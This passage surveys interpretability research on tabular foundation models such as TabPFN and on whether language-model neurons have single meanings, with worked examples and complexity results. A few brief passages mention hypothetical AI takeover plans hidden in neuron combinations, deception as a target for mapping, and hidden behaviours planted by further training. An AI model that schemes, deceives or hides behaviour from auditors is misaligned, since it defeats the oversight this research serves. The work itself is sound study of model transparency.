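Biloš and colleagues tried to predict the real weights at layer 9. Distance between rows in the original columns explained a median of 17% of their variation. Distance in the network's activity one layer earlier explained 49%, and a similarity formula fitted to that activity explained 61%. The two better predictors rely on numbers computed by the nine earlier layers, and they still leave much of the variation unexplained.

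Nobody can use the vote without first running most of the network. Someone with a pencil could therefore use a tree copied from a lender's model in place of the model, but not this rule. Biloš and colleagues write that the rules are "not claims about internal computation" and present them as testable descriptions of what the models do. Rudin's prototype networks for images have the same limitation, because only their last step is readable and it depends on the layers before it.

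Still, the rows in the vote are real cases with named columns. A loan officer can look up applicant A and judge whether she is a sensible comparison, which no one can do with a pixel rule. The vote is therefore a good starting point for explaining one decision, but as a global explanation it covers only the model's last step.

### Other studies of the layers

The earlier layers may contain a lot of repetition. Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger (2026), in *Is One Layer Enough?*, studied six tabular models and trained a separate decoder for each layer to test how well the model could predict if it stopped there. Early layers already allowed good predictions. They then built a model that applies a single layer repeatedly. It had 20% of the parameters of a six-layer model and performed about as well. A description of such a model would need to cover only one layer and the number of repeats, but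 someone would still have to work out what that layer does.

In *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) found less stability in TabPFN-2.5. They disabled attention heads one at a time while the model predicted values from two artificial formulas. The same head mattered most for both, but its effect peaked at layer 0 for a simple formula with three columns and at layer 16 for one with 50 columns. They also tried to steer the model by adding a fixed direction to its activity, a method that often works on language models, but this did not improve predictions for new rows. They attribute this to TabPFN representing the task through attention to the supplied table, which leaves no fixed direction to find. They tested steering on only one task, so the evidence for this explanation is thin, but it fits the failure of the probes across separate tables.

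These models also change quickly. The TabPFNv2 classifier that Biloš and colleagues examined has about 7 million parameters. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), Prior Labs' technical report on the current version, lists 220 million and describes a substantially different design. The layer-9 vote may not occur in this newer model.

### From one table to a whole database

Foundation models have also spread to relational data in the strict sense, in two main ways. The first is to build a model that reads linked tables directly. Hudovernik, López and colleagues (2026), in *KumoRFM-2*, describe one that would handle the shop's question about departing customers as follows:

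1. It turns the rows into nodes and the keys into edges.
2. It goes back to earlier dates, collects the records around some customers up to each date, and checks who left afterwards. These become the labelled examples.
3. Attention combines information across the rows and columns of each table, then along the keys, and finally between the examples and the customer in question.

The Relational Transformer, another model of this type, has a recent version called RT-J that learned from a large collection of real databases.

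The second way is to flatten the database with fixed summaries, such as counts and averages, and pass the result to an ordinary tabular model. Hudovernik and colleagues argue that this can lose the information needed for the prediction. Suppose customers leave when a large order is returned. One customer returned a large order and received a small one, while another received a large order and returned a small one. Summarised column by column, both have one large order and one return, so no model can tell them apart from the summaries. On an artificial dataset of this kind, models using such summaries did no better than chance, while KumoRFM-2 separated the classes perfectly.

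Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Tabular Foundation Models Excel on Relational Data They Have Never Seen*, reply that any encoder that compresses the data will fail on some pattern, and what matters is how often real databases contain it. They compared many systems on RelBench, a public collection of database tasks. The classification score is the chance, in per cent, that a random positive case ranks above a random negative one. For regression, the table gives an average error, so lower is better:

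| System | Approach | Trained for each task? | Classification | Regression error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-Rel | Flattening, then TabPFN | No | 76.70 | 1.051 |
| RelAgent | Language-model agents that build models | Yes | 76.44 | 0.934 |
| RelGNN | Graph neural network | Yes | 76.24 | 1.027 |
| RT-J, fine-tuned | Reads linked tables | Yes | 76.03 | 0.937 |
| KumoRFM-2, as published | Reads linked tables | No | 75.74 | 0.986 |
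| RDBLearn | Flattening, then a tabular model | No | 75.25 | 1.066 |
| KumoRFM-2, re-run | Reads linked tables | No | 74.83 | 1.015 |
| RT-J | Reads linked tables | No | 69.91 | 1.156 |

Models with no training on the task now match the best specially trained ones at classification. At regression, RelAgent and the fine-tuned RT-J are still clearly ahead, and KumoRFM-2 beats both flattening systems. Hudovernik and colleagues report beating RelGNN by about 5% on RelBench. But Xu and colleagues left out two RelBench datasets because answers may leak into the inputs, and RelGNN is slightly ahead on their remaining classification tasks.

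The lead is clearer for single tables. Prior Labs reports that the TabPFN-3.5 family ranks first on seven benchmarks, including one for linked tables. Carefully tuned neural networks trained on the data still do better on very large tables, and on some tables whose new rows come from a later period or an unfamiliar group, such as another hospital.

The flattening systems are also easier to explain. Xu and colleagues point out that a person or a software agent can read the database queries that produce the summaries and add a missing summary, such as "number of large orders returned". A learned encoder has no such queries to read. But the network that combines the summaries is still opaque, as in Lodhi's deep relational machines.

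How a model chooses its labelled examples also affects how hard it is to explain globally. RDBLearn draws them evenly from the past records and used about 7,800 different labels per task on average. An auditor could hold that sample fixed and copy the resulting predictor with a tree over named columns. KumoRFM-2 includes examples from the history of the customer it is assessing, and RT-J collects examples by following random links from that customer's row. Both can therefore base predictions for different customers on different examples, so a global explanation would also have to describe how the system picks them.

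## Do the parts of a deep network have separate meanings?

Named columns describe the past applicants in TabPFNv2's vote, but the numbers the network computes from those columns have no names, and neither do the neurons of a language model. Training produces these internal variables, and people have to work out afterwards what each one stands for. If they can do this for each variable separately, they can make the list of parts and meanings that a complete explanation would need first.

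In 2023, Olah and colleagues at Anthropic judged that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding, and much of the field turned to sparse autoencoders. In late 2026, several researchers went back to single neurons and argued that the field had abandoned them too early.

### Three learned features in two neurons

Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several apparently unrelated things. The leading explanation has been superposition, in which a network stores more learned features than it has neurons, as overlapping directions. Two neurons and three learned features are enough to show how this works. Each learned feature gets its own direction, 120 degrees from the other two:

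w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

If x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the strengths of the learned features, the two neurons together hold

h = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + x₃w₃

and the next layer reads feature *j* as ReLU(wⱼ · h). The product of any two different directions is cos 120° = −0.5, so each active feature takes half its strength away from the readings of the other two:

| Active features | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Readings before ReLU | Readings after ReLU |
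|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Second | −0.5 | 0.87 | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Third | −0.5 | −0.87 | −0.5, −0.5, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| First and second | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

A single active feature is recovered exactly, because ReLU removes the negative readings. When two features are active, each is recovered at half strength, and when three are active, they cancel out.

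Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often the features are active together. Suppose each of the three is active 1% of the time, independently of the others. Then in about 99 of every 100 cases where any feature is active, only one is, and the network identifies it correctly. If each is active half the time, more than half of those cases go wrong. A network that reserved one neuron for each of two features could not represent the third at all. Small networks trained on artificial data learn overlapping arrangements when their features are rarely active.

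Neuron 1 responds to all three features, so studying it alone would not reveal a single meaning. The meanings belong to directions in the space of neuron activations rather than to individual neurons.

A network can have mixed neurons even when it has enough neurons to give each feature its own. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a LessWrong post, distinguishes mixed neurons from a shortage of space, which is only one possible explanation for them. For instance, a network with two neurons could store two features along the diagonals (1, 1) and (1, −1). Both neurons would respond to both features, but the directions are perpendicular, so the next layer can read each feature exactly.

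### Why autoencoders don't agree on a list

If superposition is the right account, a sparse autoencoder should recover the hidden directions. But Astral Codex Ten reports that by 2024 or 2025, different teams mapping the same model were getting different results. An autoencoder's training starts from random numbers, so two runs on the same network may not learn the same set of features. The labels given to features also turned out to be less precise than they looked. A feature that seemed to mean "God" might respond to any awe-inspiring text, or to text with no logical connection to God.

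The sparsity penalty can even favour the wrong dictionary. Suppose a network marks every mention of a US state with one direction and every mention of Texas with another, at right angles to the first. A mention of Texas activates both with strength 1. An autoencoder could describe this in two ways:

| Dictionary | Active for "Texas" | Total activity | Penalty at λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "US state" and "Texas" | Both | 2.00 | 0.20 |
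| "US state other than Texas" and "Texas, a US state" | Only the latter | 1.41 | 0.14 |

The combined feature points halfway between the two original directions, and by Pythagoras it needs a strength of only √2. Both dictionaries rebuild the activity perfectly, so training leads to the one with the lower total strength. An auditor who used its general feature to find every mention of a state would miss Texas. Researchers call this absorption. A larger dictionary might have fifty features, one for each state, and no general feature. This is called splitting, and Ameisen and colleagues found it when larger transcoders broke up the idea of "during".

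The usual quality scores don't always distinguish good dictionaries from bad ones, since an autoencoder can produce features that look readable even for a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. Every dictionary also leaves some activity unexplained, which is why Ameisen and colleagues' graphs needed error nodes. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* quotes Olah's remark that much of what is in networks may be effectively unobservable, like dark matter.

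### Months on a circle

A further problem arises if a learned feature isn't a single direction. Goodfire's *the world inside neural networks* gives examples of curved representations. Language models represent the days of the week and the months of the year in loops, and the years of history along a smooth curve. In image models, colours lie on surfaces organised by hue, saturation and lightness. The network that adds by rotation is another example.

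A network might represent the twelve months as points spaced 30 degrees apart on a circle. An autoencoder with four learned features could align them with January, April, July and October, and describe February as 0.87 parts January and 0.5 parts April. An autoencoder with twelve features could give each month its own. Both reconstruct the points exactly, but the sparsity penalty is lower with twelve features, since February's penalty is 1 instead of 1.37. If the network also tracked the day, a larger autoencoder could learn 365 features. The number of features therefore depends on the size of the autoencoder's dictionary, while the network may only be storing an angle. Labelling the twelve features by month is accurate, but the labels don't show that the network places December next to January.

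Olah argued in 2024 that most existing work could adapt to learned features with several dimensions, and might even get easier. Representations that weren't mathematically linear would be a much bigger problem, and researchers would have to start again. A circle of months looks like the easier case, because researchers can treat its two dimensions as one unit. A parts list would then include angles and positions as well as things that are present or absent.

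Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, expects researchers to need different tools for different parts of a network. In Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, he describes a "rabbit" feature in a vision model that takes up a few dimensions, with the ears in one place and the face in another. But he considers the layers of neurons fairly tractable as they are, the claim his colleague Nick Cammarata set out to defend.

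### The cat-and-car neuron

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that researchers had misread the best-known evidence for superposition, which he had helped to publish. The most famous example is a neuron in InceptionV1, a Google image classifier from 2014, that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

He looked at the same pictures again and saw that they share a V shape. Pool-table corners and bullet-train noses also activate the neuron, while round shapes suppress it. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, a revision of the essay on 30 October clarified that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V shape as their common feature. This claim is weaker than saying the neuron simply detects V shapes. A pure V detector should respond as strongly to two bare lines as to a cat with the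 same outline. If the neuron responds more strongly to the cat, "V shape" is only part of the description.

An older LessWrong post, *what are polysemantic neurons*, describes a sensible way to check such ideas. If the neuron detected "sleekness", snakes and ferrets should activate it too. The post reports that such experiments found that only cats and cars activated it. The pool table and the bullet train are the kind of extra cases this test needs, so the earlier experiments may have missed the pattern because nobody had thought to look for a V.

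People are good at finding a theme in any set of pictures after seeing them, so a rereading like this needs independent support. A language-model neuron gives a better example. It fired mostly on "pr" but also on scrambled-looking strings in web addresses, and Cammarata thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture. In a passage quoted by the newsletter thezvi, he recounts that he decoded the strings and found they contained "pr" words, a theme he couldn't have fitted to them just by looking.

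Cammarata's strongest evidence against superposition comes from retraining. In the original InceptionV1, almost none of the neurons in the last layer made sense. He made ordinary improvements to the architecture, kept the size and training data the same, and found that 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Superposition suggests that smaller networks should pack more unrelated things into each neuron. Instead, the smaller networks had coarser neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, and the larger ones had separate neurons for specific cars.

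This tests the two explanations against each other, but a classifier with a fixed list of labels may have far less to store than a language model. Cammarata proposes that the apparent mixtures that remain come from "recursive generalization", in which a neuron that detects one pattern comes to detect related ones during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". That history explains why the same neuron detects both "iy" and "do it yourself", but a person who wants to predict when it fires still has to know about both, whether or not we call them one meaning.

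### From 1.7% to 90%

Reports of the essay often put its figures side by side, which makes the change look larger than anyone has measured:

| Model | What researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, 2023 | Neurons that OpenAI's automated method could interpret, by its most generous measure | 1.7% |
| GPT-2 XL, 2026 | Neurons with one main meaning, in a random sample of 500 | About 70% |
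| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | Neuron poles with one main job | About 90% |

The 70% figure comes from *AI models may not be so opaque after all* in the Hindustan Times. It concerns the same model as the 1.7% figure, but the tools and the standard were different. As thezvi points out, nobody has made a like-for-like comparison between 1.7% and 90%. A sample of 500 also has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. If the 70% holds for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, about 92,000 would still lack one main meaning.

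The last row counts poles, and it takes a little arithmetic to see why that matters. Many current language models use gated neurons. If *x* is the neuron's input, its activity is

a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

where *g* and *u* are lists of weights and SiLU is a smoother relative of ReLU. With g · x = 4 and u · x = −2, the activity is about −8. The neuron can therefore be strongly active in either direction, and each direction is a pole. Counting them separately is reasonable, because they have opposite effects on the rest of the network.

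But it is also lenient, because a high share of poles with a single meaning can't rule out superposition. In the earlier example of two neurons that stored three learned features, Neuron 1 is positive only for the first feature and negative for the other two, while Neuron 2 is positive only for the second and negative only for the third. Three of the four poles therefore have a single meaning, even though the network was built to be in superposition. Also, if 90% of poles had a single meaning and the two poles of a neuron were independent, only 81% of neurons would have a single meaning at each pole.

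Another 7% or so of the poles had two related jobs, and Cammarata doesn't yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%. He calls the audit preliminary and warns against taking its percentages too precisely. They depend on how much weak activity the analyst includes. A "Titanic" neuron, for example, also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

*NeuronScope* (2026) takes the opposite approach, using a group of language-model agents to split neurons up. It breaks each description into small conditions that an experiment could refute, then clusters them by meaning. It reports an average of about five clusters per neuron in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B when the refinement step is left out. One neuron might have separate clusters for causation and for the use of prepositions. The same neuron could be described as having five clusters or as having "one main job with offshoots", so the count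 alone won't settle the dispute.

### What a neuron adds to the answer

Most of this evidence concerns what makes a neuron fire. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked instead at what each neuron contributes. A neuron adds *a* × *w* to the running list of numbers that the layers pass along, where *a* is its activity and *w* never changes. The neuron can therefore change only how much of *w* it adds or subtracts.

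One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires both for a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, it pushes the model towards the word "John". The neuron seems to mix unrelated topics when judged only by its inputs, and an automatic description of what activates it doesn't mention John.

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. They also found that what a neuron adds keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. A list of the network's parts would be much harder to use if every layer had a separate vocabulary. Each fact is still spread over many neurons, but those neurons generally stand for things related to it.

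The words "at once" matter because a neuron whose positive pole adds one concept and whose negative pole adds another still passes this test, since it never adds both together. A reader who knows that a neuron adds "John" also still doesn't know when it does so. For this neuron, the reader would need to know about Gospels and password crackers.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a model's computations can be described as sparsely with neurons as with the learned features of sparse autoencoders, which were supposed to replace them. About 100 neurons are enough to control how the model makes verbs agree with their subjects. If the two descriptions are equally sparse, neurons have the advantage of being exact, because using them doesn't require training a second network that leaves something out.

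The practical results are more mixed. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap report that neurons detect harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Using neurons to steer a model's behaviour works about as well as using trained methods. Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that further training had added to models.

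### Do the descriptions predict anything?

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, put written descriptions to the test. They worked with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and software agents ran experiments on each neuron and wrote a description of it. Three of their results matter most here:

- Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activity at each step raised the model's loss by only 2.9%.
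- A judge model that saw only the description could tell passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy.
- When the researchers replaced a neuron's strong activity with the activity that the description predicted, they recovered 73% of the damage that could be recovered after switching the neuron off.

The second result is less impressive than it sounds because almost no random text is about Colorado, so passages that activate a "Colorado" neuron are easy to tell apart from random ones. Suppose a neuron fires strongly on one passage in a thousand, and the judge makes mistakes 5% of the time on both kinds of text. In 100,000 passages, it would correctly flag 95 of the 100 where the neuron fires strongly, but it would also flag 4,995 others. Fewer than 2% of the flagged passages would be correct. A harder test would use passages on similar topics, such as Utah.

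The simulation result is stronger because it tests whether the description is good enough to replace the neuron. It resembles the test Gao proposed, in which predicted activity replaces the neuron's real activity. But Tigges and colleagues restricted the simulation to strong activity, and small errors that matter little in one neuron could add up over thousands. They also say that some neurons are polysemantic, such as their Colorado neuron, which has a rare second role involving tornadoes.

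The weak activity is also somewhat suspect. A 2.9% rise in loss is small, but like average fidelity, it can hide the rare behaviour an auditor cares about most.

### Knowing the parts and knowing the combination

IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* quotes Neel Nanda calling the essay "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him.

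His deeper objection, as the Hindustan Times reports it, is that one may understand some of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee the full picture. In a deliberately silly example, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one for socks. Ordinary arithmetic can produce this kind of combined effect. Let *p* and *s* be 1 when the two neurons are active and 0 otherwise, and suppose a neuron in the next layer computes ReLU(p + s − 1.5). Either neuron alone gives zero, but both together give 0.5, which the descriptions "pointed objects" and "socks" would not reveal.

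Models trained on tables have the same problem on a smaller scale. The names of the loan model's three columns didn't reveal the oddity about pay rises, which came from how the tree combined the columns. Clear meanings for neurons would give a deep network something like named columns, which a table has before anyone trains a model on it. But a deep network has far more combinations to consider. GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion pairs of neurons, and even more groups of three.

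Cammarata replies by comparing interpretability to a crossword, in which each solved part constrains the parts around it. In passages that thezvi quotes, he suggests that understanding a whole network may be easier than understanding only the parts that matter most, such as those involved in deception. He thinks "deception" is probably several smaller things that nobody will recognise until they have mapped the parts around them. He hopes this might be most of what interpretability needs, but calls that highly speculative. Nobody has yet mapped enough of a large language model to see whether the work speeds up as more parts are understood.

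The choice of texts is another weakness. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks what data Goodfire used and points out that a description should work in unfamiliar situations, where people most need one. The post suggests trying gibberish, jailbreaks, system prompts, tokens known to make models behave strangely, and patterns that a model can only learn from the prompt itself. It also proposes that, at a minimum, the explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than just reading the prompt does.

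### An experiment that could settle it

The two sides could agree on a test in advance, using one open language model:

1. Draw neurons at random from every layer and write a description of each, covering both poles, what activates them and what they add. Set a limit on the length of a description.
2. Score the descriptions on new texts, including near misses and the unusual kinds that testingthewaters lists. Have a second team write its own descriptions of the same neurons and check whether the two sets make the same predictions.
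3. Replace the real activity with the predicted activity, first for one neuron, then for a whole layer, then for every layer at once. Include weak activity, and measure how much worse the model gets each time.
4. Choose groups of neurons that have never been strongly active together, predict from their descriptions and connections what the model will do if someone activates them all, and then try it.
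5. Do the same with a sparse autoencoder's learned features and with random directions, under the same limit on length.

If the model still works after the third step and the predictions in the fourth come true, Cammarata is right in the sense needed to explain a whole model. If replacing one part at a time works but replacing a whole layer ruins the model, the descriptions capture something real but leave out too much. If the descriptions pass the third step but fail the fourth, Nanda's worry about combinations is correct. If random directions do about as well as neurons, the descriptions mostly reflect the skill of whoever writes them.

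## Can a faithful description be short enough to read and feasible to find?

Even if researchers could name every part of a network and predict what any combination of parts does, the full description might be too long to read, and finding a shorter one, if it existed, might take too much computing time. Either problem can occur without the other. For example, a decision tree with 4,000 leaves is already a complete description of itself, but it is too large for a person to take in. A network might also follow a short rule that nobody manages to discover.

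### Counting interactions

A table with 20 columns has 190 pairs of columns, 1,140 triples and about a million combinations of any size. A patient reader could look through 190 heat maps, one for each pair. A 224 by 224 colour photograph has 150,528 inputs, which form about 11.3 billion pairs. Viewing the heat maps for these pairs alone would take about 360 years at one a second.

These numbers are upper limits, because a model may leave most possible interactions unused. The pneumonia model kept ten of its 1,035 pairs. Interactions can also repeat. A convolutional network slides the same filters across the image, so one sentence about a filter covers the same interaction at thousands of positions. The length of a description therefore depends on both the model and what the description's language can express.

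### Odd or even

Suppose a model has 20 yes-or-no columns and answers "yes" when an odd number of them are 1. Changing any single column changes the answer, so a decision tree must test all 20 and needs a separate leaf for each of the 1,048,576 possible inputs. If all inputs are equally common, a tree that tests only 19 columns is right only half the time. An additive model with pair terms does no better, because its single-column and pair terms are all zero and it gives every input a score of 0.5.

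Yet one sentence describes the model completely, and a network with 20 neurons can compute it. If *s* is the number of ones, the formula

ReLU(s) − 2 ReLU(s − 1) + 2 ReLU(s − 2) − … − 2 ReLU(s − 19)

gives 1 when *s* is odd and 0 when it is even. For three ones, it gives 3 − 4 + 2 = 1.

So a network can be simple even when a tree fails to copy it. For example, an exact tree copy of the network that adds by rotation would need a leaf for each of the 12,769 inputs, because changing either number always changes the answer. But Nanda and colleagues could describe the network in a few lines because they used cosines.

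The description language has to be restricted, though. "It outputs whatever its weights compute" is short and perfectly faithful, but readers learn nothing from it. A useful description has to let people work out the model's answers with reasonable effort.

### Facts that don't compress

The odd-or-even rule is short because it describes a pattern, but many facts follow no pattern. Suppose a language model has memorised the birthdays of a million people. If all 365 days are equally likely, each birthday takes log₂ 365, or about 8.5, bits to record. Any description, in any language, that lets a reader recover all the birthdays would need about 8.5 million bits on average, or just over a megabyte. A printed list would fill 20,000 pages at 50 people per page.

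Hendrycks and Hiscott are therefore right that a paragraph can't capture everything in a model like this. But a good explanation could consist of a short account of how the network looks up a birthday and a long list of birthdays that people consult as needed. It is uncertain whether real networks can be separated into a lookup procedure and a list of facts. Shone and Dunlap found that each fact is spread over many neurons.

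A model of tabular data can have a shorter description because the facts it uses can stay outside it. A lender's customer records, for example, stay in the database, and the model only has to contain the rule for using them. Even TabPFN takes the past applicants as input. A language model stores much of its knowledge in its weights, together with the procedures that use it, so a complete description has to cover both.

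### How much work a question takes

Computer scientists have studied the search problem more precisely. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, proposed comparing types of model by how much work it takes to answer questions about them. Their questions concern single decisions. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, added questions about the whole model. Both groups sort the questions into complexity classes:

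- **P**: a computer can answer in a number of steps that grows like a fixed power of the model's size. Doubling the size might multiply the time by four or eight.
- **NP**: a single example is enough to confirm a "yes" quickly, but finding that example may take exponentially long.
- **coNP**: a single counterexample is enough to confirm a "no" quickly.
- **Σ₂ᵖ**: a "yes" requires finding something and then ruling out every counterexample to it.
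- **#P**: the task is to count all the solutions instead of finding one.

A problem is "complete" for a class if it is as hard as anything in that class. If P and NP are different, as most researchers believe, no method can answer any of the complete problems below quickly in every case. The table combines both groups' results for models with yes-or-no columns:

| Question | Asked about | Decision tree | Linear model | Neural network |
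|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most *k* columns reverse the decision? | One applicant | P | P | NP-complete |
| Do these columns settle the decision, whatever the others are? | One applicant | P | P | coNP-complete |
| | All applicants | P | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
| Is there a set of at most *k* columns that settles it? | One applicant | NP-complete | P | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| | All applicants | P | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
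| If these columns stay fixed, how often does the decision stay the same? | One or all | P | #P-complete | #P-complete |

Networks are never easier than trees or linear models, which supports the usual view that networks are harder to explain. Neither of the other two is easier overall.

Depth also seems to matter. Barceló and colleagues proved that, under a further standard assumption, the question about changing at most *k* columns is harder for some deep networks than for shallower ones. For example, it is harder with 36 layers than with 6. The result covers only this question and networks whose weights have limited precision.

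### When the global question is easier

For trees and networks, it is easier to find the smallest set of columns that determines every applicant's decision than the smallest set that determines one applicant's decision. This is surprising because the global set has to work for every applicant.

A single applicant can have a huge number of minimal explanations. Suppose a model approves anyone who passes at least 10 of 20 tests. For an applicant who passes all 20, passing any 10 is enough for approval, so each set of 10 is a minimal explanation, and there are 184,756 such sets. The number of minimal explanations can grow exponentially with the number of columns.

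The whole model has only one minimal set of columns. It contains every column that, if changed alone, would reverse at least one possible applicant's decision. A program can therefore go through the columns in any order, drop each one that never matters, and always end up with the same set. For a tree, it can do this quickly by comparing pairs of leaves. For a network, Bassan and colleagues point out that it takes only about one run of verification software (a program that proves facts about networks) per column, though each run may be slow.

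Linear models reverse this pattern. To explain one applicant's decision, a program sorts the columns by how strongly they support it and keeps the strongest ones until the remaining columns can't reverse it. Determining whether a column can change the decision for any possible applicant is harder. Suppose five yes-or-no columns are worth 1, 31, 47, 62 and 85 points, and the model approves applicants with at least 110 points. The one-point column matters only if some of the others add up to exactly 109, as 47 and 62 do. If the threshold were 115, the column would never matter, because no combination of the others adds up to 114. The four other columns have only 16 combinations to check, but 60 columns would have more than a billion billion.

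This difficulty depends on large or very precise weights. If every column is worth a whole number of points between −10 and 10, as in RiskSLIM, 60 columns can produce at most 1,201 different totals, so a program can keep a list of the reachable ones.

The global set also tells the reader less than a global explanation usually does, because it lists the columns that matter without showing how the model uses them. For an image classifier, nearly every pixel probably affects the classification of some possible image, so the unique smallest set may include almost every pixel.

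### Additive models and Shapley values

Some questions about a model are hard to answer even when people can read the model. *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) shows that, for additive models, the difficulty of finding the smallest set of columns that settles one decision depends on the type of column. A program can find this set quickly if each column has a short fixed list of values. If columns vary continuously, the search is still quick when the model uses smooth curves made of simple polynomials, but it becomes hard when a neural network computes each curve.

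The global question of whether a column ever matters, however, is coNP-complete for columns with a few values but in P for continuous columns with smooth curves. A likely reason is that a smooth total takes every value between its lowest and highest, so there are no gaps like the missing 114 to search for.

For neural curves, *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* offers a practical way to explain single decisions. Bassan and colleagues compared it with a standard method that tries to remove columns one by one in a fixed order. On a credit dataset, their explanations averaged 3.8 columns and took 133 seconds, compared with 12.4 columns and 474 seconds for the standard method. On home-equity loan data, their explanations were also shorter (5.6 columns against 15.6) but took longer (318 seconds against 146). Testing sample points instead of proving each step took 5 to 7 seconds, but the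 verification software could confirm only 31% of the resulting explanations on the credit data and 25% on the loan data.

A small change in the question can make Shapley values much harder to compute. For an additive model that predicts a number, exact values for one prediction are often easy to compute. If the columns are independent, each column's share is its curve's value minus the curve's average. Levi-Yosefi and colleagues studied a measure of how far the predictions shift, whether up or down. They proved that exact Shapley values for this measure are #P-hard to compute (at least as hard as any problem in #P), even for a linear model of a single table.

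The proof starts from the problem of counting the ways to pick numbers from a list so that they add up to a given target. It uses a linear model with a column for each number and an extra probe column worth 1. Restoring the probe column increases or decreases the total shift, depending on whether the numbers still missing add up to at least the target. The probe's Shapley values in several versions of the model can therefore be used to count the selections that reach the target. With the numbers 3, 5 and 8, five selections add up to at least 8 and three add up to at least 9, so two add up to exactly 8. A fast way to compute exact Shapley values would therefore give a fast way to solve every counting problem of this kind.

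The result also holds for linked tables, even when the model is a one-layer graph network with no ReLU or similar function and no table has more than three columns. With a fixed set of columns, the time grows only moderately as rows are added, but for a program that tries every subset of the columns, each extra column doubles the number of subsets to check. A linear model is still one of the easiest models to read, since this hardness result is about one particular summary of the model.

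### Searching for circuits

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, asked similar questions about neurons instead of columns. They call a circuit sufficient if its neurons still produce the network's output when all the others are removed. Finding a sufficient circuit of limited size is NP-complete for one input and Σ₂ᵖ-complete for all inputs, so the global problem is harder, unlike in the search for columns. Many different circuits may produce the same output, so a program can't narrow its search to a single answer and has to check each candidate on every input.

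The problem remains hard even if the network is shallow or the circuit only has to be close to the smallest. But a program can find, in polynomial time, a circuit that works on one input and contains at least one essential neuron. With 1,000 neurons, it could list them in any order and use binary search to find a neuron where removing all those before it preserves the output, but removing that neuron too changes it. This takes about ten tests, as long as removing all 1,000 would change the output. The neuron it finds is essential to the circuit that remains, but hundreds of the others may be unnecessary.

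Adolfi and colleagues think existing tools often find circuits of this weaker kind. One well-known tool removes components one at a time when removing them has little effect. This procedure runs too quickly to solve the hard problem in general. That could explain why the resulting circuits often contain unnecessary parts and stop matching the network on new inputs.

Identifying which neurons respond strongly to one given set of inputs and not to another is also in P, so finding candidates for a "Colorado" neuron is computationally easy. Working out which neurons together produce an answer is the hard part, and Nanda's objection to neuron labels also applies there.

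### What hardness proofs leave open

All these results concern the worst case. Researchers prove that questions about networks are hard by constructing networks that behave like logic circuits. For inputs of 0 or 1, ReLU(1 − x) computes "not x" and ReLU(x + y − 1) computes "x and y", so a network can encode any logic puzzle. A method that worked on every network would have to solve all these puzzles, but training may never produce the networks that encode them.

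Even NP-complete problems are often manageable in practice. Software for logic puzzles solves many large cases, and Adolfi and colleagues suggest translating the search for single-input circuits into such puzzles. They accept that trained networks might have a helpful structure but say the evidence so far is against this, since existing tools often find unfaithful or oversized circuits. This evidence is weak because the tools could be failing for other reasons, such as treating the wrong things as the network's parts.

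A question that is easy to compute also doesn't guarantee a readable model. Most questions in the table are in P even for a tree with 4,000 leaves. Barceló and colleagues say that interpretability usually depends on people, and they don't claim that their definition is the right one.

### Proofs that get shorter with understanding

One line of research tries to measure how well someone understands a network by how much computation that understanding saves. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) studies small one-layer transformers that pick the largest number from a list. Running such a network on every possible input proves its exact accuracy but takes the most computation. Someone who understands the network should be able to prove a good lower bound on its accuracy with less computation.

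Suppose the list has four numbers, each with 64 possible values, which makes 16,777,216 inputs. If the network attends mainly to the largest number and copies it, a proof can start by checking that the network attends more to the larger number in each of the 2,016 possible pairs of different values. But the network also attends slightly to the other numbers. The short proof doesn't track how this affects each input, so it has to allow for the worst case and might guarantee a much lower accuracy than the network has.

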